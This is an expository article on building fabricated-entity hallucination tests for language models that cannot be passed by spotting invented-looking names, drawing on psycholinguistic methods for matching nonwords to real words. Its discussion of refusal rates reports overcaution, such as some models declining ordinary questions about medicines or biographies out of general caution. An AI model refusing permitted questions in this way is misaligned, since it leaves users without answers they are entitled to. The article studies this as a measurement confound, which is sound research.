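# Building fabricated-entity hallucination tests that models cannot solve from surface cues

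## What a fabricated-entity test is meant to measure

A fabricated-entity test checks whether a language model makes things up. The tester asks the model about a person, place, drug or event that does not exist and counts any substantive answer as a hallucination. For example, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B, a small 2024 model from Google, for the capital of Karvistan, a country that does not exist. A model fails this item if it names a capital and passes if it replies that it has no information about such a country. A tester would naturally conclude from a pass that the model knows the limits of its knowledge.

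That conclusion also assumes that the form of the name did not reveal the answer. This is doubtful for Karvistan, which Galeone and colleagues put in a group of names whose "phonology alone signals non-existence". Someone who knows little geography might decline to name the capital just because the word sounds made up, and a model might do the same. The sound is then a surface cue, which is a property of a name's form or the question's wording that helps predict whether the entity is real without knowing anything about it. Where surface cues work, a good score may reflect only skill at spotting invented-looking names.

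### Models, tokens and hallucinations

A language model is a program trained to predict how text continues, using a very large collection of writing called the training corpus. It processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, so a name's form for the model is not quite the form a human reader sees. The number of tokens in a name depends on the tokenizer, the procedure that splits up the text. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found that a set of athletes' names took 2 to 8 tokens each under the tokenizer of the smaller models in the Polish Bielik family, and 4 to 11 under the tokenizer of the larger ones.

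Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the basic reason models make things up is that training requires them to always guess the next word, whether or not they have anything to go on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that most evaluations work like school exams, where a guess may earn a mark but a blank cannot. A fabricated-entity test reverses this by giving a mark only when the model declines to guess.

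Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but incorrect statement. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that conflicts with the training corpus or with text the user supplied, whether or not the output is true. By that definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 and that gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. The difference hardly matters for an invented entity, because neither the world nor the corpus contains anything about it. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) counts any information a model gives about a non-existent concept as a hallucination by definition. Much of the method's appeal is that the tester needs no answer key.

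The rule is weaker when the name itself contains information. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well models recognise people and their work. Invented competition medallists had recognition scores of 0.00 to 0.01, but invented research papers scored 0.06. A model can guess a paper's topic and venue from a descriptive title, and the judge could not always mark the guess wrong.

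The tester hopes to see abstention, which means that the model declines to give information about the entity or says that it is unknown. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) considers three causes of abstention: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values, as when someone asks how to pick a lock. A fabricated-entity test concerns the gap in knowledge, but the tester cannot see which cause produced a given refusal.

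### Three routes to a correct refusal

Testers hope that a model declines to answer a question about Karvistan because it recalls nothing about Karvistan. Anthropic found roughly this kind of mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit pushes the model towards saying that it lacks the information. When the question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a component that represents known entities inhibits this circuit, and the model answers. For the unknown "Michael Batkin", nothing inhibits the circuit, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. "Michael Batkin" looks like an ordinary English name, so its form is unlikely to explain the original refusal. But if Claude recognises a name and knows nothing else about the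 person, the known-entity component may still inhibit the circuit, causing Claude to make up an answer.

A model may also decline to answer because the name looks invented. Gemma 2-2B refused 40% of 30 questions about obviously invented names like Karvistan. It refused only 13% of 30 subtler questions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", which Galeone and colleagues designed so that only knowledge of the world would expose them. The gap could be explained by the model responding to the sound of a name. However, the subtler questions involve dates, numbers and institutions, and a model may refuse such questions less often for reasons unrelated to the names.

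A model may also decline questions about invented entities out of general caution, because some models readily refuse anything that sounds unfamiliar, or even whole subjects. The Gemma models in Bang and colleagues' tests would not discuss any medicines, real or invented, so they declined questions about invented drugs for reasons unrelated to the drugs being invented. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that the newer Gemma-4-12B declined 52 to 64% of the time on real Polish athletes, writers and musicians but 3% of the time on cities, which looks like a general caution about biographies. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

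A high refusal rate does not by itself prove general caution, because a model may refuse questions whose answers it does not know. In *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted only 13% of the invented names but also refused 83% of questions that Wikipedia answers. Bang and colleagues count those refusals as false because they assume that the training corpus contained the answers, but a small model does not retain everything in its corpus. Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, refused only 8% of the questions and got 17% of them right. If Llama retained about as much, it had good reason to refuse about four in five questions, and its caution reduced its correct answers from a possible 17% to 9%. That is a loss of roughly half, but much smaller than a false refusal rate of 83% suggests.

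Other evidence does suggest that Llama-3.1-8B is cautious. It was among the models that abstained most on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts, and these models also tended to abstain more than others on common real concepts, where lack of knowledge is a less likely reason for abstaining.

A single refusal can also involve more than one route. Brzezinka found that Gemma-4-12B refused 24% of questions about famous athletes, 81% about obscure real ones and 64% about invented ones. The refusals on famous athletes suggest caution, since the model had presumably seen their names often. The higher rate for obscure athletes suggests failed recall. If the look of the names had driven the refusals, the model should have refused most often on invented athletes. It refused more often on obscure real ones, although with 42 names in each group the difference between 81% and 64% is uncertain.

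In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, the frontier models almost always refused or withheld recognition when given invented names, and most of the remaining errors came from smaller open models. When nearly every item ends in a refusal, the score alone can't show whether the model failed to recognize the name or used surface cues to tell that it was invented.

### Detectors and probes

Some researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question, instead of its answer. A detector is any procedure that uses a model's activations or output to predict whether the model knows an entity or will hallucinate. A common type is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

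The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three real names scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two invented names scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The real name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a real and an invented name, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

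Probes do very well on this measure. Brzezinka's probes separated famous from invented entities at 0.99 to 1.00 in the Bielik models, and Galeone and colleagues reached 1.000 in Gemma 2-2B. But the invented names in the Gemma set were all designed to be clearly non-existent from the name alone, so a probe that responded only to form could have scored just as high. The detectors in both studies also separated famous from obscure real entities, with no invented names involved, at 0.96 or above. This is good evidence that the activations carry some information about familiarity, but it does not rule out form, because famous and obscure names can also differ in spelling and length. On the Polish names in Brzezinka's other study, a classifier given only the characters of each name, with no access to the tested model, separated real from invented names at 0.786.

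A model's behaviour does not always reflect what a probe can detect in its activations. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once, even though a probe could detect familiarity almost perfectly from their activations. So when a model makes up a biography, its activations may still have marked the name as unfamiliar.

### The same problem in lexical decision

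Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. Some strings are nonwords, such as "flirp", which could be English words but are not. Researchers use the task to study how people store and find words, assuming that a correct "yes" requires the participant to have the word in memory.

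The assumption fails if words and nonwords look different. If the words are "table" and "garden" and the nonwords are "xqtrb" and "zzfkp", a participant can sort them by checking for vowels, without recognising any of them. Smaller differences have the same effect to a lesser degree, so psycholinguists have developed methods for matching nonwords to words.

Lexical decision is a close but inexact parallel to a fabricated-entity test. In lexical decision, a correct "yes" is evidence that the participant remembers the word. A fabricated-entity test relies on a correct "no", which requires no stored item, so it measures what the model does when it has nothing to recall. Participants in lexical decision also know that some of the strings are fake, whereas a question about the capital of Karvistan presupposes that the country exists. Finally, an experimenter can safely assume that adult English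 speakers know the word "garden", but a tester cannot safely assume which villages or minor athletes a given model knows about.

### Non-existent, unknown and odd-looking

Three properties of a test item are easy to confuse: the entity does not exist, the model has no information about it, and its name looks odd. Each can occur without at least one of the others. The table shows combinations of these properties, with how a model would respond to each if it relied only on recall and if it relied only on how the name looks.

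| Item | Exists | Model can recall facts | Name looks invented | If recall decides | If form decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | yes | yes | no | answers | answers |
| Vanuatu | yes | usually | to some readers | answers | declines |
| A lower-league Polish athlete | yes | few or none | no | declines | answers |
| Treaty of Valmora | no | none | no | declines | answers |
| Karvistan | no | none | yes | declines | declines |

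A test made of items like France and Karvistan cannot show whether a model relies on recall or on the form of a name, because both predict the same responses. Items like Vanuatu, a real country whose name may sound invented, can help separate the two. Galeone and colleagues included ten real items of this sort, and Gemma 2-2B answered six correctly. The researchers counted no false positives (refusals of real questions) among their 55 real questions, so the other four were apparently wrong answers. The odd-sounding names therefore did not seem to make the model decline, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on form. Vanuatu appears in a great deal of text, and the model's recognition of the name may have outweighed its sound.

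A fabricated-entity test should use only made-up entities, not fictional ones such as Sherlock Holmes, about whom a model can recall a great deal. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) separates the two, and a web search found no match for its made-up entities. It is also hard to prove that something does not exist. Jung and Gonen treat a concept as non-existent if it has no exact match in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and they accept that a few real concepts may slip through.

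"Unknown" has to mean unknown to the tested model, not just obscure to people. Galeone and colleagues chose 20 real but uncommon facts, such as the capital of Nauru, that they thought Gemma 2-2B might not recall confidently, but it got all 20 right. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by testing the model first. They class an entity as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right and unknown if it gets every fact wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess can still put an entity in the wrong class.

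Many contrasts change two of these properties at once. Itai and colleagues pair "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The wording is otherwise identical, so it can't reveal which novel is real. But the novels differ in fame as well as existence, and either difference could explain why a model responds differently to the two questions.

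Without text or tools from its users, a model has only its training data to draw on. It can at most detect that it learned nothing about the invented Treaty of Valmora, and much the same is true of a real athlete whom the training data barely mentions. In both cases the right response is to decline. Jung and Gonen found that models treat the two cases alike to a fair degree. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real ones, compared with 0.322 for common ones. This similarity is the best reason to use invented entities, as stand-ins for the many real things a model has learned little or nothing about.

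A model or detector that sharply separates invented entities from equally unknown real ones deserves suspicion. It may be relying on surface cues. Brzezinka raises the other explanation, that a model can register that an entity exists while holding no usable facts about it.

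## How psycholinguists match nonwords to real words

In a lexical decision task, the nonwords determine how much a participant has to know to recognise a word. New, Bourgin and colleagues (2023) point out in *UniPseudo* that response times no longer reflect normal reading when participants can recognise words just by checking for vowels.

### How nonwords change the result

Evans, Lambon Ralph and Woollams (2012), in *What's in a word?*, measured this effect by giving three groups of students the same short, rare English words mixed with different nonwords. One group saw consonant strings such as FJK, another saw pronounceable nonwords such as FET, and the third saw nonwords such as FEA, which sounds like the real word "fee". Half of the real words were easy to picture (FUR) and half were hard (OWE). How easy a word is to picture depends on its meaning, so it should affect response times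 only if participants process that meaning.

When the nonwords were consonant strings, participants recognised the easily pictured words only 16 milliseconds faster than the others. The advantage grew to 59 milliseconds with nonwords like FET and 111 with nonwords like FEA. In a companion task, a related or unrelated word appeared just before each target, such as "wood" before LOG or "oven" before LIP. The benefit of a related word grew across the same three types of nonword, from 8 to 32 to 59 milliseconds. Participants relied more on meaning as it became harder to tell words from nonwords by their form.

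The evidence is less consistent for nonwords that sound like real words. In some earlier experiments, they increased the benefit of a related word no more than ordinary pronounceable nonwords did, or even reduced it. Evans and colleagues point out that the sound-alikes in those experiments were not much harder to reject. They slowed rejection by about 40 milliseconds at most, compared with 184 in Evans and colleagues' own priming task.

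Easy nonwords also make people appear to know more words. *The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project (EPLeP)* (Marson, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.4 million responses from 1,416 English speakers. Three of its experiments used the same words, about half of them simple words such as "age", and changed only the nonwords.

| Nonwords in the list | Example | Nonwords correctly rejected | Time to reject | Simple words correctly accepted | Time to accept |
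|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal letter strings | iprwvca | 99% | 580 ms | 90% | 683 ms |
| Simple nonwords | plief | 96% | 775 ms | 81% | 791 ms |
| Real stem plus real suffix | plungable | 91% | 860 ms | 78% | 797 ms |

Participants accepted 90% of the simple words when the alternatives were strings like "iprwvca", but 81% when the alternatives were nonwords like "plief". This is probably because someone who doesn't know a rare word can still see that it looks more English than "iprwvca". Participants in one experiment are unlikely to have had larger vocabularies than those in the other. If so, about nine percentage points of the higher score came from how the words looked, not from knowing them.

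How hard a nonword is to reject also depends on the rest of the list. In a fourth experiment, Marson and colleagues mixed all three kinds of nonword in equal numbers. Participants correctly rejected 82% of the items like "plungable", down from 91% when these were the only nonwords, probably because such items look more like words when many of the others are obviously not words.

### The features that experimenters match

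Experimenters try to stop people from using form alone to tell nonwords from real words by making the two similar on measurable features. Nonwords can resemble real words to different degrees. *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords* describes ratings from extremely typical of a language to barely acceptable.

The simplest feature to match is length, in letters and in syllables. Experimenters also match the structure of each syllable, which has up to three parts. The nucleus is the vowel, the onset is what comes before it, and the coda is what comes after it. "Park" has the onset p, the nucleus a and the coda rk. The nonword "palt" has the same structure with a different coda.

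Other features depend on a lexicon, a list of the language's words. Suppose a lexicon contains only cup, bun, bus, bump, cap and ship. The table compares the pronounceable nonword "bup" with the consonant string "bkp".

| Feature | bup | bkp |
|---|---|---|
| Length in letters | 3 | 3 |
| Words containing each letter pair | bu: 3, up: 1 | bk: 0, kp: 0 |
| Neighbours | 3 (cup, bun, bus) | 0 |
| Mean edit distance to the five nearest words | 1.2 | 2.0 |

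Letter-pair frequency, or bigram frequency, is how common a string's adjacent letter pairs are. The table gives type frequency, which is the number of different words that contain a pair. Token frequency also weights each word by how often people use it, so "bus" adds more to the count for "bu" than "bump" does.

A string's neighbours are the words that differ from it by one substituted letter. *Orthographic uncertainty* describes the number of neighbours, often called Coltheart's N, as the best-known measure of how typical a spelling is. But the measure ignores some close resemblances. "Bump" has one more letter than "bup", so it does not count as a neighbour, and many long words have no neighbours at all. Yarkoni, Balota and Yap (2008), in *Moving beyond Coltheart's N*, judged this definition too restrictive and proposed another measure, OLD20.

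OLD20 uses edit distance, the smallest number of letters that one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one string into another. If d₁ to d₂₀ are the distances from a string to its 20 nearest words, then:

OLD20 = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀) / 20

The small lexicon has too few words for this, so the table uses the nearest five. "Bup" is one edit away from cup, bun, bus and bump, and two edits away from cap, which gives a mean of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2. A lower value means the string is closer to real words.

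OLD20 largely tracks length. The correlation between the two was 0.85 among the words in Marson and colleagues' experiments, and they advise users of their data to rely on length instead. They also found that OLD20 can mislead when a list mixes different kinds of nonword. Participants rejected less wordlike items faster across all the nonwords, but tended to reject them more slowly within each kind. The overall pattern arose because illegal strings had high OLD20 values and were very easy to reject, while items like "plungable" had low values and were hard to reject.

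A nonword that sounds exactly like a real word is called a pseudohomophone, and it can still match real words on spelling. Evans and colleagues used two sets of pronounceable nonwords, ordinary ones like FET and pseudohomophones like FEA. Both sets were comparable to the real words in neighbours and letter pairs. Yet participants took 812 milliseconds to reject the ordinary nonwords and 1,038 to reject the pseudohomophones, and they wrongly accepted 6% of the ordinary nonwords and 12% of the pseudohomophones. The two spelling measures did not capture what made the pseudohomophones harder.

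### Changing letters

For a long time, experimenters made nonwords by changing a letter or two in a real word, as in "cleam" from "clean". The English Lexicon Project, a large American lexical decision study, made more than 40,000 nonwords this way. It varied whether the change came early, in the middle or late in the word, so that participants could not learn to check one place.

The method preserves length and most letter pairs, but the original word often remains recognisable. New and colleagues give the example of "addomen", which plainly comes from "abdomen". The problem is worse in long words because changing one letter leaves more of the original intact. A participant who thinks of "abdomen" is no longer responding only to the nonword, and earlier studies found that the frequency of the original word affects how quickly people reject the altered one.

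Changing a single letter also gives every nonword at least one neighbour, the word it came from. But of 100 eight-letter French words that New and colleagues checked, 30 had no neighbour, meaning no other word was one character away. In a list made this way, any item without a neighbour must therefore be a real word.

### Building strings from legal parts or random letters

Researchers can also build nonwords from scratch by following the language's phonotactic rules, which govern what sounds can follow one another. In *358,534 Nonwords*, Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart (2002) modelled these rules and the matching spelling rules for one-syllable words in Australian and southern British English. To create the ARC Nonword Database, they combined sounds into possible syllables and then spelled them. Of its 358,534 items, 48,534 sound like real words and are labelled, so experimenters can include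 or avoid them. They can also select items by features such as number of neighbours and letter-pair frequency.

The ARC database covers only single-syllable English nonwords. A complete list of longer nonwords would be unmanageable, because joining every ARC item to every other would produce about 129 billion two-syllable strings. The database also doesn't start from a particular real word when it supplies candidates, so the experimenter must do the matching.

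WordGen, a 2004 program for Dutch, English, German and French, builds nonwords from random letters instead of choosing them from a stored list. It discards strings until it finds one that is not a word and has the length, number of neighbours and letter-pair frequencies that the experimenter requested. New and colleagues note that strict requirements can make this slow, and that people unused to such statistics may struggle to choose requirements that yield good nonwords. A string can also meet the letter-pair targets without having a plausible syllable structure, because the targets do not cover how the pairs fit together.

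### How Wuggy works

Wuggy, a 2010 program, uses a real word as a template. It starts with a lexicon of words already divided into syllables and splits each syllable into onset, nucleus and coda. It then records which parts follow which and how often. These records form a chain of permitted transitions, and any path through the chain spells a string in which each part follows the previous one in at least one real word.

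To illustrate the procedure, suppose the lexicon has only eight words: park, bark, dark, mark, malt, daft, craft and pin. The template is "park". Two words in the lexicon begin with p, and one of them has a as its next letter. The coda after a is rk in four words, ft in two and lt in one.

Wuggy next restricts the chain to paths that fit the template. "Park" has a one-letter onset, a one-letter nucleus and a two-letter coda, which excludes the onset of "craft" and the coda of "pin". This leaves four onsets (p, b, d and m), one nucleus (a) and three codas (rk, ft and lt), which make 12 strings. Six are real words from the lexicon, and the other six are paft, palt, baft, balt, dalt and maft. By default, Wuggy also keeps two-thirds of the template's parts unchanged. Of the six nonwords, only "paft" and "palt" keep two of the three parts of "park".

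The remaining step is to compare transition frequencies with those of the template:

| String | Start to p | p to a | a to coda | Total difference from "park" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| park | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| paft | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| palt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

"Paft" is the closer match. With its full English lexicon, Wuggy produces both strings for "park", along with "paze", "parn" and "paff".

A full lexicon permits too many strings to list and rank in this way. Wuggy therefore starts by allowing only transitions whose frequencies are very close to the template's, and gradually widens the range until it finds a candidate. Wuggy narrows the chain before generating strings, so stricter requirements make it faster, whereas they make WordGen slower.

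For the two-syllable word "border", the Wuggy documentation lists the nonwords "bowper", "bowmer", "curder", "besder" and "berber". Each keeps four of the six parts of "border". But "Berber" is also the name of a North African people. A generator can only exclude words in its lexicon, and a lexicon of ordinary vocabulary will lack many names. This rarely matters in lexical decision, but in a fabricated-entity test the tester would have labelled a real entity as invented.

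Keeping two-thirds of the parts also means that a reader may be able to guess the original word from a long nonword. The documentation's examples include "concruborations" for "congratulations" and "proforror" for "professor". Wuggy still changes more of a long word than the letter-changing method does.

### The British Lexicon Project

The British Lexicon Project used Wuggy on a large scale. Its researchers paid 78 students and staff at Royal Holloway, University of London, to make lexical decisions for about 16 hours each. Marson and colleagues list 28,730 words and 27,137 nonwords for the project. Each participant saw half of the words and an equal number of nonwords, 28,730 items in all.

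The researchers made a nonword for each word, using four criteria:

- The nonword had the same syllables and the same structure within each syllable as the word.
- It differed from the word in exactly one part if the word had one syllable, and in exactly two parts if it had two.
- The frequencies of its transitions were as close as possible to the word's.
- It kept the word's morphological structure (its division into meaningful parts) where possible, so a plural word received a nonword that looked like a plural.

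These criteria closely control a nonword's structure, and the fourth goes beyond Wuggy's default settings. But they don't cover the number of neighbours, OLD20, whether the nonword sounds like a real word, or what it might bring to mind.

The project also shows how hard it is to interpret responses when people don't know many of the real items. Its word list included words as rare as two occurrences per 100 million words of text, and participants mistook up to a quarter of the words for nonwords. At first they responded faster to words than to nonwords, as people usually do in this task, but after roughly 16 blocks of 500 items they became faster on the nonwords. The researchers think participants felt they were seeing more nonwords than words and adjusted their expectations. Alternatively, participants may have learned to recognise how Wuggy's nonwords look. Researchers can check for this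 with LD1NN, an algorithm that classifies each item by its resemblance to earlier ones.

### UniPseudo

Wuggy recombines parts from the whole lexicon, so its nonwords may lose features of the particular words under study. For example, French present participles end in -ant, but New and colleagues point out that Wuggy will not reliably keep this ending. Their generator, UniPseudo, works only from a list of words the experimenter supplies, so if every word on the list is a present participle, every nonword will end in -ant.

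UniPseudo builds a nonword from overlapping three-letter groups, or trigrams, and keeps track of where each one occurs in a word. A six-letter word has four trigrams, in letters 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. The program picks an opening trigram at random, with common ones more likely. It then picks a trigram from the second position that begins with the last two letters of the first, and repeats this step to the end of the word. The nonword "tensus" combines *ten* from "tennis", *ens* from "pensée", *nsu* from "consul" and *sus* from "dessus".

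The method needs no division into syllables and works for any alphabetic or syllabic language. New and colleagues recommend supplying at least 100 words of the same length. For words of three to five letters, they advise using letter pairs, because trigrams produce strings too close to existing words. They also suggest generating about three times as many nonwords as needed and choosing the best by hand, so the selection still depends partly on the experimenter's judgement. In *Around the world in 60 words*, van Rijn, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a related method with groups of five letters to make nonwords for vocabulary tests.

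New and colleagues compared UniPseudo with Wuggy on eight-letter French words. They looked up how many words in a French database contain each item's trigrams. The average was 974 for the real words, 943 for UniPseudo's nonwords and 789 for Wuggy's. This result favours UniPseudo partly because it samples trigrams directly, while Wuggy works with parts of syllables. In a similar comparison with uninflected English words, the trigrams in UniPseudo's nonwords were significantly more common than those in the real words.

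Neighbours are a harder test, because neither program selects for them. New and colleagues counted how many items in samples of 100 were one character away from a different real word, and found 70 for the real words, 32 for UniPseudo and 6 for Wuggy. A participant could therefore do better than chance on either set of nonwords by judging any string that closely resembles another word to be a real word. Letter changing has the opposite problem, because all 100 of its nonwords were one character away from a real word.

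### Real word parts inside nonwords

Some nonwords seem wordlike because they contain real morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry meaning. "Gasful" is not a word, but "gas" and "-ful" both mean something. Several studies have found that people take longer to reject "gasful" than "gasfil", because "-fil" is not a suffix. Marson and colleagues' experiments show the same effect on a large scale with items like "plungable". They combined 200 real stems with 27 suffixes, following English spelling rules, and kept 4,499 combinations that did not occur in their reference texts. In the experiment that mixed all the kinds of nonword, participants wrongly accepted 18% of these items as words, compared with 4% of the simple nonwords.

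Accepting "plungable" is a slightly different mistake from accepting "plief". English speakers can form new words with "-able", so a participant who has never learned "plungable" can still use linguistic knowledge to recognise its parts, and may reasonably think it means "able to be plunged".

A generator that ignores morphemes will still produce some by accident. New and colleagues found that 19 of 100 UniPseudo nonwords consisted of a real root with at least one real affix (a prefix or suffix), compared with 7 of 100 from Wuggy. These accidental morphemes may explain some of UniPseudo's greater resemblance to real words. To avoid them in their simple nonwords, Marson and colleagues removed every Wuggy string that ended in one of their suffixes or in s.

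*The role of morphology in novel word learning* found that real suffixes helped people learn the meanings of new words in sentences. Endings that were merely frequent did not help, which suggests that the suffixes helped because they carry meaning.

### Nonwords that evoke meaning

Even a nonword without real morphemes may mean something to a reader. *The processing of pseudoword form and meaning in production and comprehension* concludes that nonwords "clearly are not semantically empty". Part of the evidence is sound symbolism, people's tendency to associate certain sounds with certain meanings. Nonwords also take on meaning by resembling existing words. *Durational Differences of Word-Final /s/ Emerge From the Lexicon* reports earlier work in which the estimated meanings of nonwords helped predict how quickly people rejected them and how long speakers took to pronounce them.

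Researchers can estimate such meanings with distributional models, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Some of these models also learn numbers for short sequences of letters, so they can represent a string that never appeared in any text by combining the numbers for its parts. A nonword made of sequences that are common in medical terms would get numbers similar to those of the medical terms.

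*A Word or Two About Nonwords* (2021) tested whether meaning affected people's responses to 27,079 nonwords in the British Lexicon Project. Semantic neighbourhood density measures how closely other words surround an item in meaning, and orthography-to-semantics consistency measures how similar an item is in meaning to words that look like it. Higher values on either measure helped people accept real words but made nonwords harder to reject. Wuggy had closely matched these nonwords to real words in structure, but they still differed in how strongly they suggested a meaning.

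Estimated meaning also affects memory. In *False memories from nowhere*, participants memorised lists of nonwords and then tried to recognise them. They were more likely to "remember" a nonword they had never seen if its estimated meaning was close to those of the nonwords on the list. Spelling limits this evidence for meaning, because the model derived the meanings from letter sequences. Nonwords with similar estimated meanings will often have similar spellings, which alone could cause some of the false memories.

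Experimenters can more easily attribute the effects of real stems and suffixes to meaning, because they can compare items such as "gasful" and "gasfil" that differ by a single letter. For other nonwords, researchers have not cleanly separated the effects of meaning from those of spelling. None of the generators described above matches nonwords to words on estimated meaning, so an experimenter who wants to control for it has to measure it after generating the candidates and discard those that differ too much from the real words.

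## How matched nonwords can still be told from real words

Nonwords can match real words in length, syllable structure and letter pairs and still differ from them in ways nobody measured. König, Calude and Coxhead, in *Using character-grams to automatically generate pseudowords and how to evaluate them*, point out that existing generators have rules for building nonwords but no formal criteria for evaluating them. One way to evaluate a list is to test whether a procedure with no dictionary can separate its nonwords from real words.

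### Classifying each string by its resemblance to earlier ones

LD1NN, which the psychologists Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert introduced in 2011, is such a procedure. It imitates a participant who has no vocabulary but remembers every string shown so far and whether it was a word. Keuleers, in *ldknn*, the manual for a software version, gives three steps:

1. Compute the edit distance between the current string and every earlier string.
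2. Find the earlier string or strings at the smallest distance.
3. Use the share of words among them as the predicted chance that the current string is a word.

Suppose an experiment presents six strings in this order:

| Order | String | Type | Nearest earlier strings (distance) | Predicted chance of "word" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mint | word | none | no prediction |
| 2 | gelb | nonword | mint (4) | 1 |
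| 3 | mist | word | mint (1) | 1 |
| 4 | golb | nonword | gelb (1) | 0 |
| 5 | mast | word | mist (1) | 1 |
| 6 | malb | nonword | mast, gelb, golb (2) | 1/3 |

LD1NN is wrong about "gelb", when it has only one earlier string for comparison, and then favors the correct answer for the remaining four. It can do this because the words on the list resemble each other and so do the nonwords.

A logistic regression then tests whether the predictions separate the two types over the whole list. If p is the predicted chance of "word", the regression fits:

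log(odds that the string is a word) = a + b × p

The odds are the chance that the string is a word divided by the chance that it is not. If resemblance to earlier strings doesn't help predict whether a string is a word, b is close to 0 and the odds ratio, e^b, is close to 1. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds are three times as high for a string whose nearest predecessors were all words as for one whose nearest predecessors were all nonwords. The manual's example is a mock experiment with 500 English words and 500 Basque words used as nonwords, where resemblance should be a strong clue.

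Aguasvivas, Carreiras and colleagues (2018) report in *SPALEX* that LD1NN gave ratios from 0.34 to 4.1 for earlier large lexical decision experiments. If a list had equal numbers of words and nonwords, LD1NN were equally accurate on both, and every prediction were 0 or 1, a ratio of 4.1 would mean that LD1NN classifies about 67% of the strings correctly.

A ratio below 1 is also a clue, because it means strings tend to resemble earlier strings of the opposite type. Making nonwords by changing letters in real words could produce this pattern, because after "abdomen" has appeared, the nearest earlier string to "addomen" is a real word. In the same imaginary list, a ratio of 0.34 would let a participant get about 63% right by answering the opposite of what LD1NN predicts.

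Aguasvivas and colleagues also ran LD1NN on their study, an online Spanish vocabulary test with Wuggy nonwords, and got an average of 2.6. They found this reassuring because it was within the range of earlier studies, but some of those studies may also have had biased lists. The meaning of the figure is also unclear. They describe a ratio of 3 as LD1NN being three times more likely to choose words than nonwords. Each participant saw 70 words and 30 nonwords, so by that definition a list with no clues would score about 2.3, only slightly below 2.6. If 2.6 is instead the odds ratio from the regression, a list with no clues would score 1, which would mean the Wuggy nonwords were noticeably different from the words.

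Keuleers and Brysbaert also compared LD1NN's predictions with response times from three large studies. They found that people accepted words faster when the algorithm was biased towards "word" and more slowly when it was biased against it. We would expect this if participants learn resemblances between items during the experiment, and Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen (2022) cite several studies in which processing one item influenced responses to later ones. But a word that resembles other words on the list probably also resembles many words in the language, which could speed up responses without any learning during the experiment.

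A list can also pass LD1NN and still contain clues, because the algorithm compares strings only with others in the same experiment, while a reader of English can compare them with every word they know. A nonword might be at least as similar to the earlier words as to the earlier nonwords and still look unlike English.

### Differences that experimenters can sense

In 2000 the psychologist Kenneth Forster found that experimenters can predict which of two matched items people will respond to faster. The items must still differ in some way that the matching missed, and experimenters are sensitive to it even if they can't say what it is. An experimenter who chooses items by hand could therefore unintentionally pick ones that favour the expected result.

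In *Recognition times for 62 thousand English words*, Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert list this kind of bias among the weaknesses of small experiments. In their own online study, a computer randomly drew 70 words and 30 nonwords for each session from pools of 61,851 words and 329,851 Wuggy nonwords, so nobody chose which words appeared with which nonwords. However, random drawing does not remove a difference between real words and nonwords that is present throughout Wuggy's output.

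Researchers are still commonly advised to select nonwords by hand. New and colleagues say that taking roughly one in three nonwords from UniPseudo's randomly ordered list should limit systematic bias. This spreads the choices evenly over the list, but Forster's result suggests that factors experimenters are unaware of influence which nonwords look good to them.

### Three-sound sequences in BabySLM

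A systematic difference between real words and Wuggy's nonwords turned up in BabySLM, a benchmark for language models that learn from speech or from transcribed sounds. Its lexical decision task pairs real words with Wuggy nonwords, and the model should find the real word more probable. In *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) checked how well the real word could be identified from the sounds alone in 17,706 of these pairs.

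They gave each string a phonotactic score, which is the log-probability of its sounds under a simple model of which sounds follow which. For a string w with sounds φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the three-sound version is:

S(w) = Σ log P(φᵢ | φᵢ₋₂, φᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of a sound given the two before it, and the sum includes markers for the start and end of the string. The model learns these probabilities from a list in which every word counts once, however common it is. It reserves a little probability for sequences absent from the list, so that a single new sequence does not give the whole string zero probability. The two-sound version is the same, except that each sound's probability depends only on the one before it.

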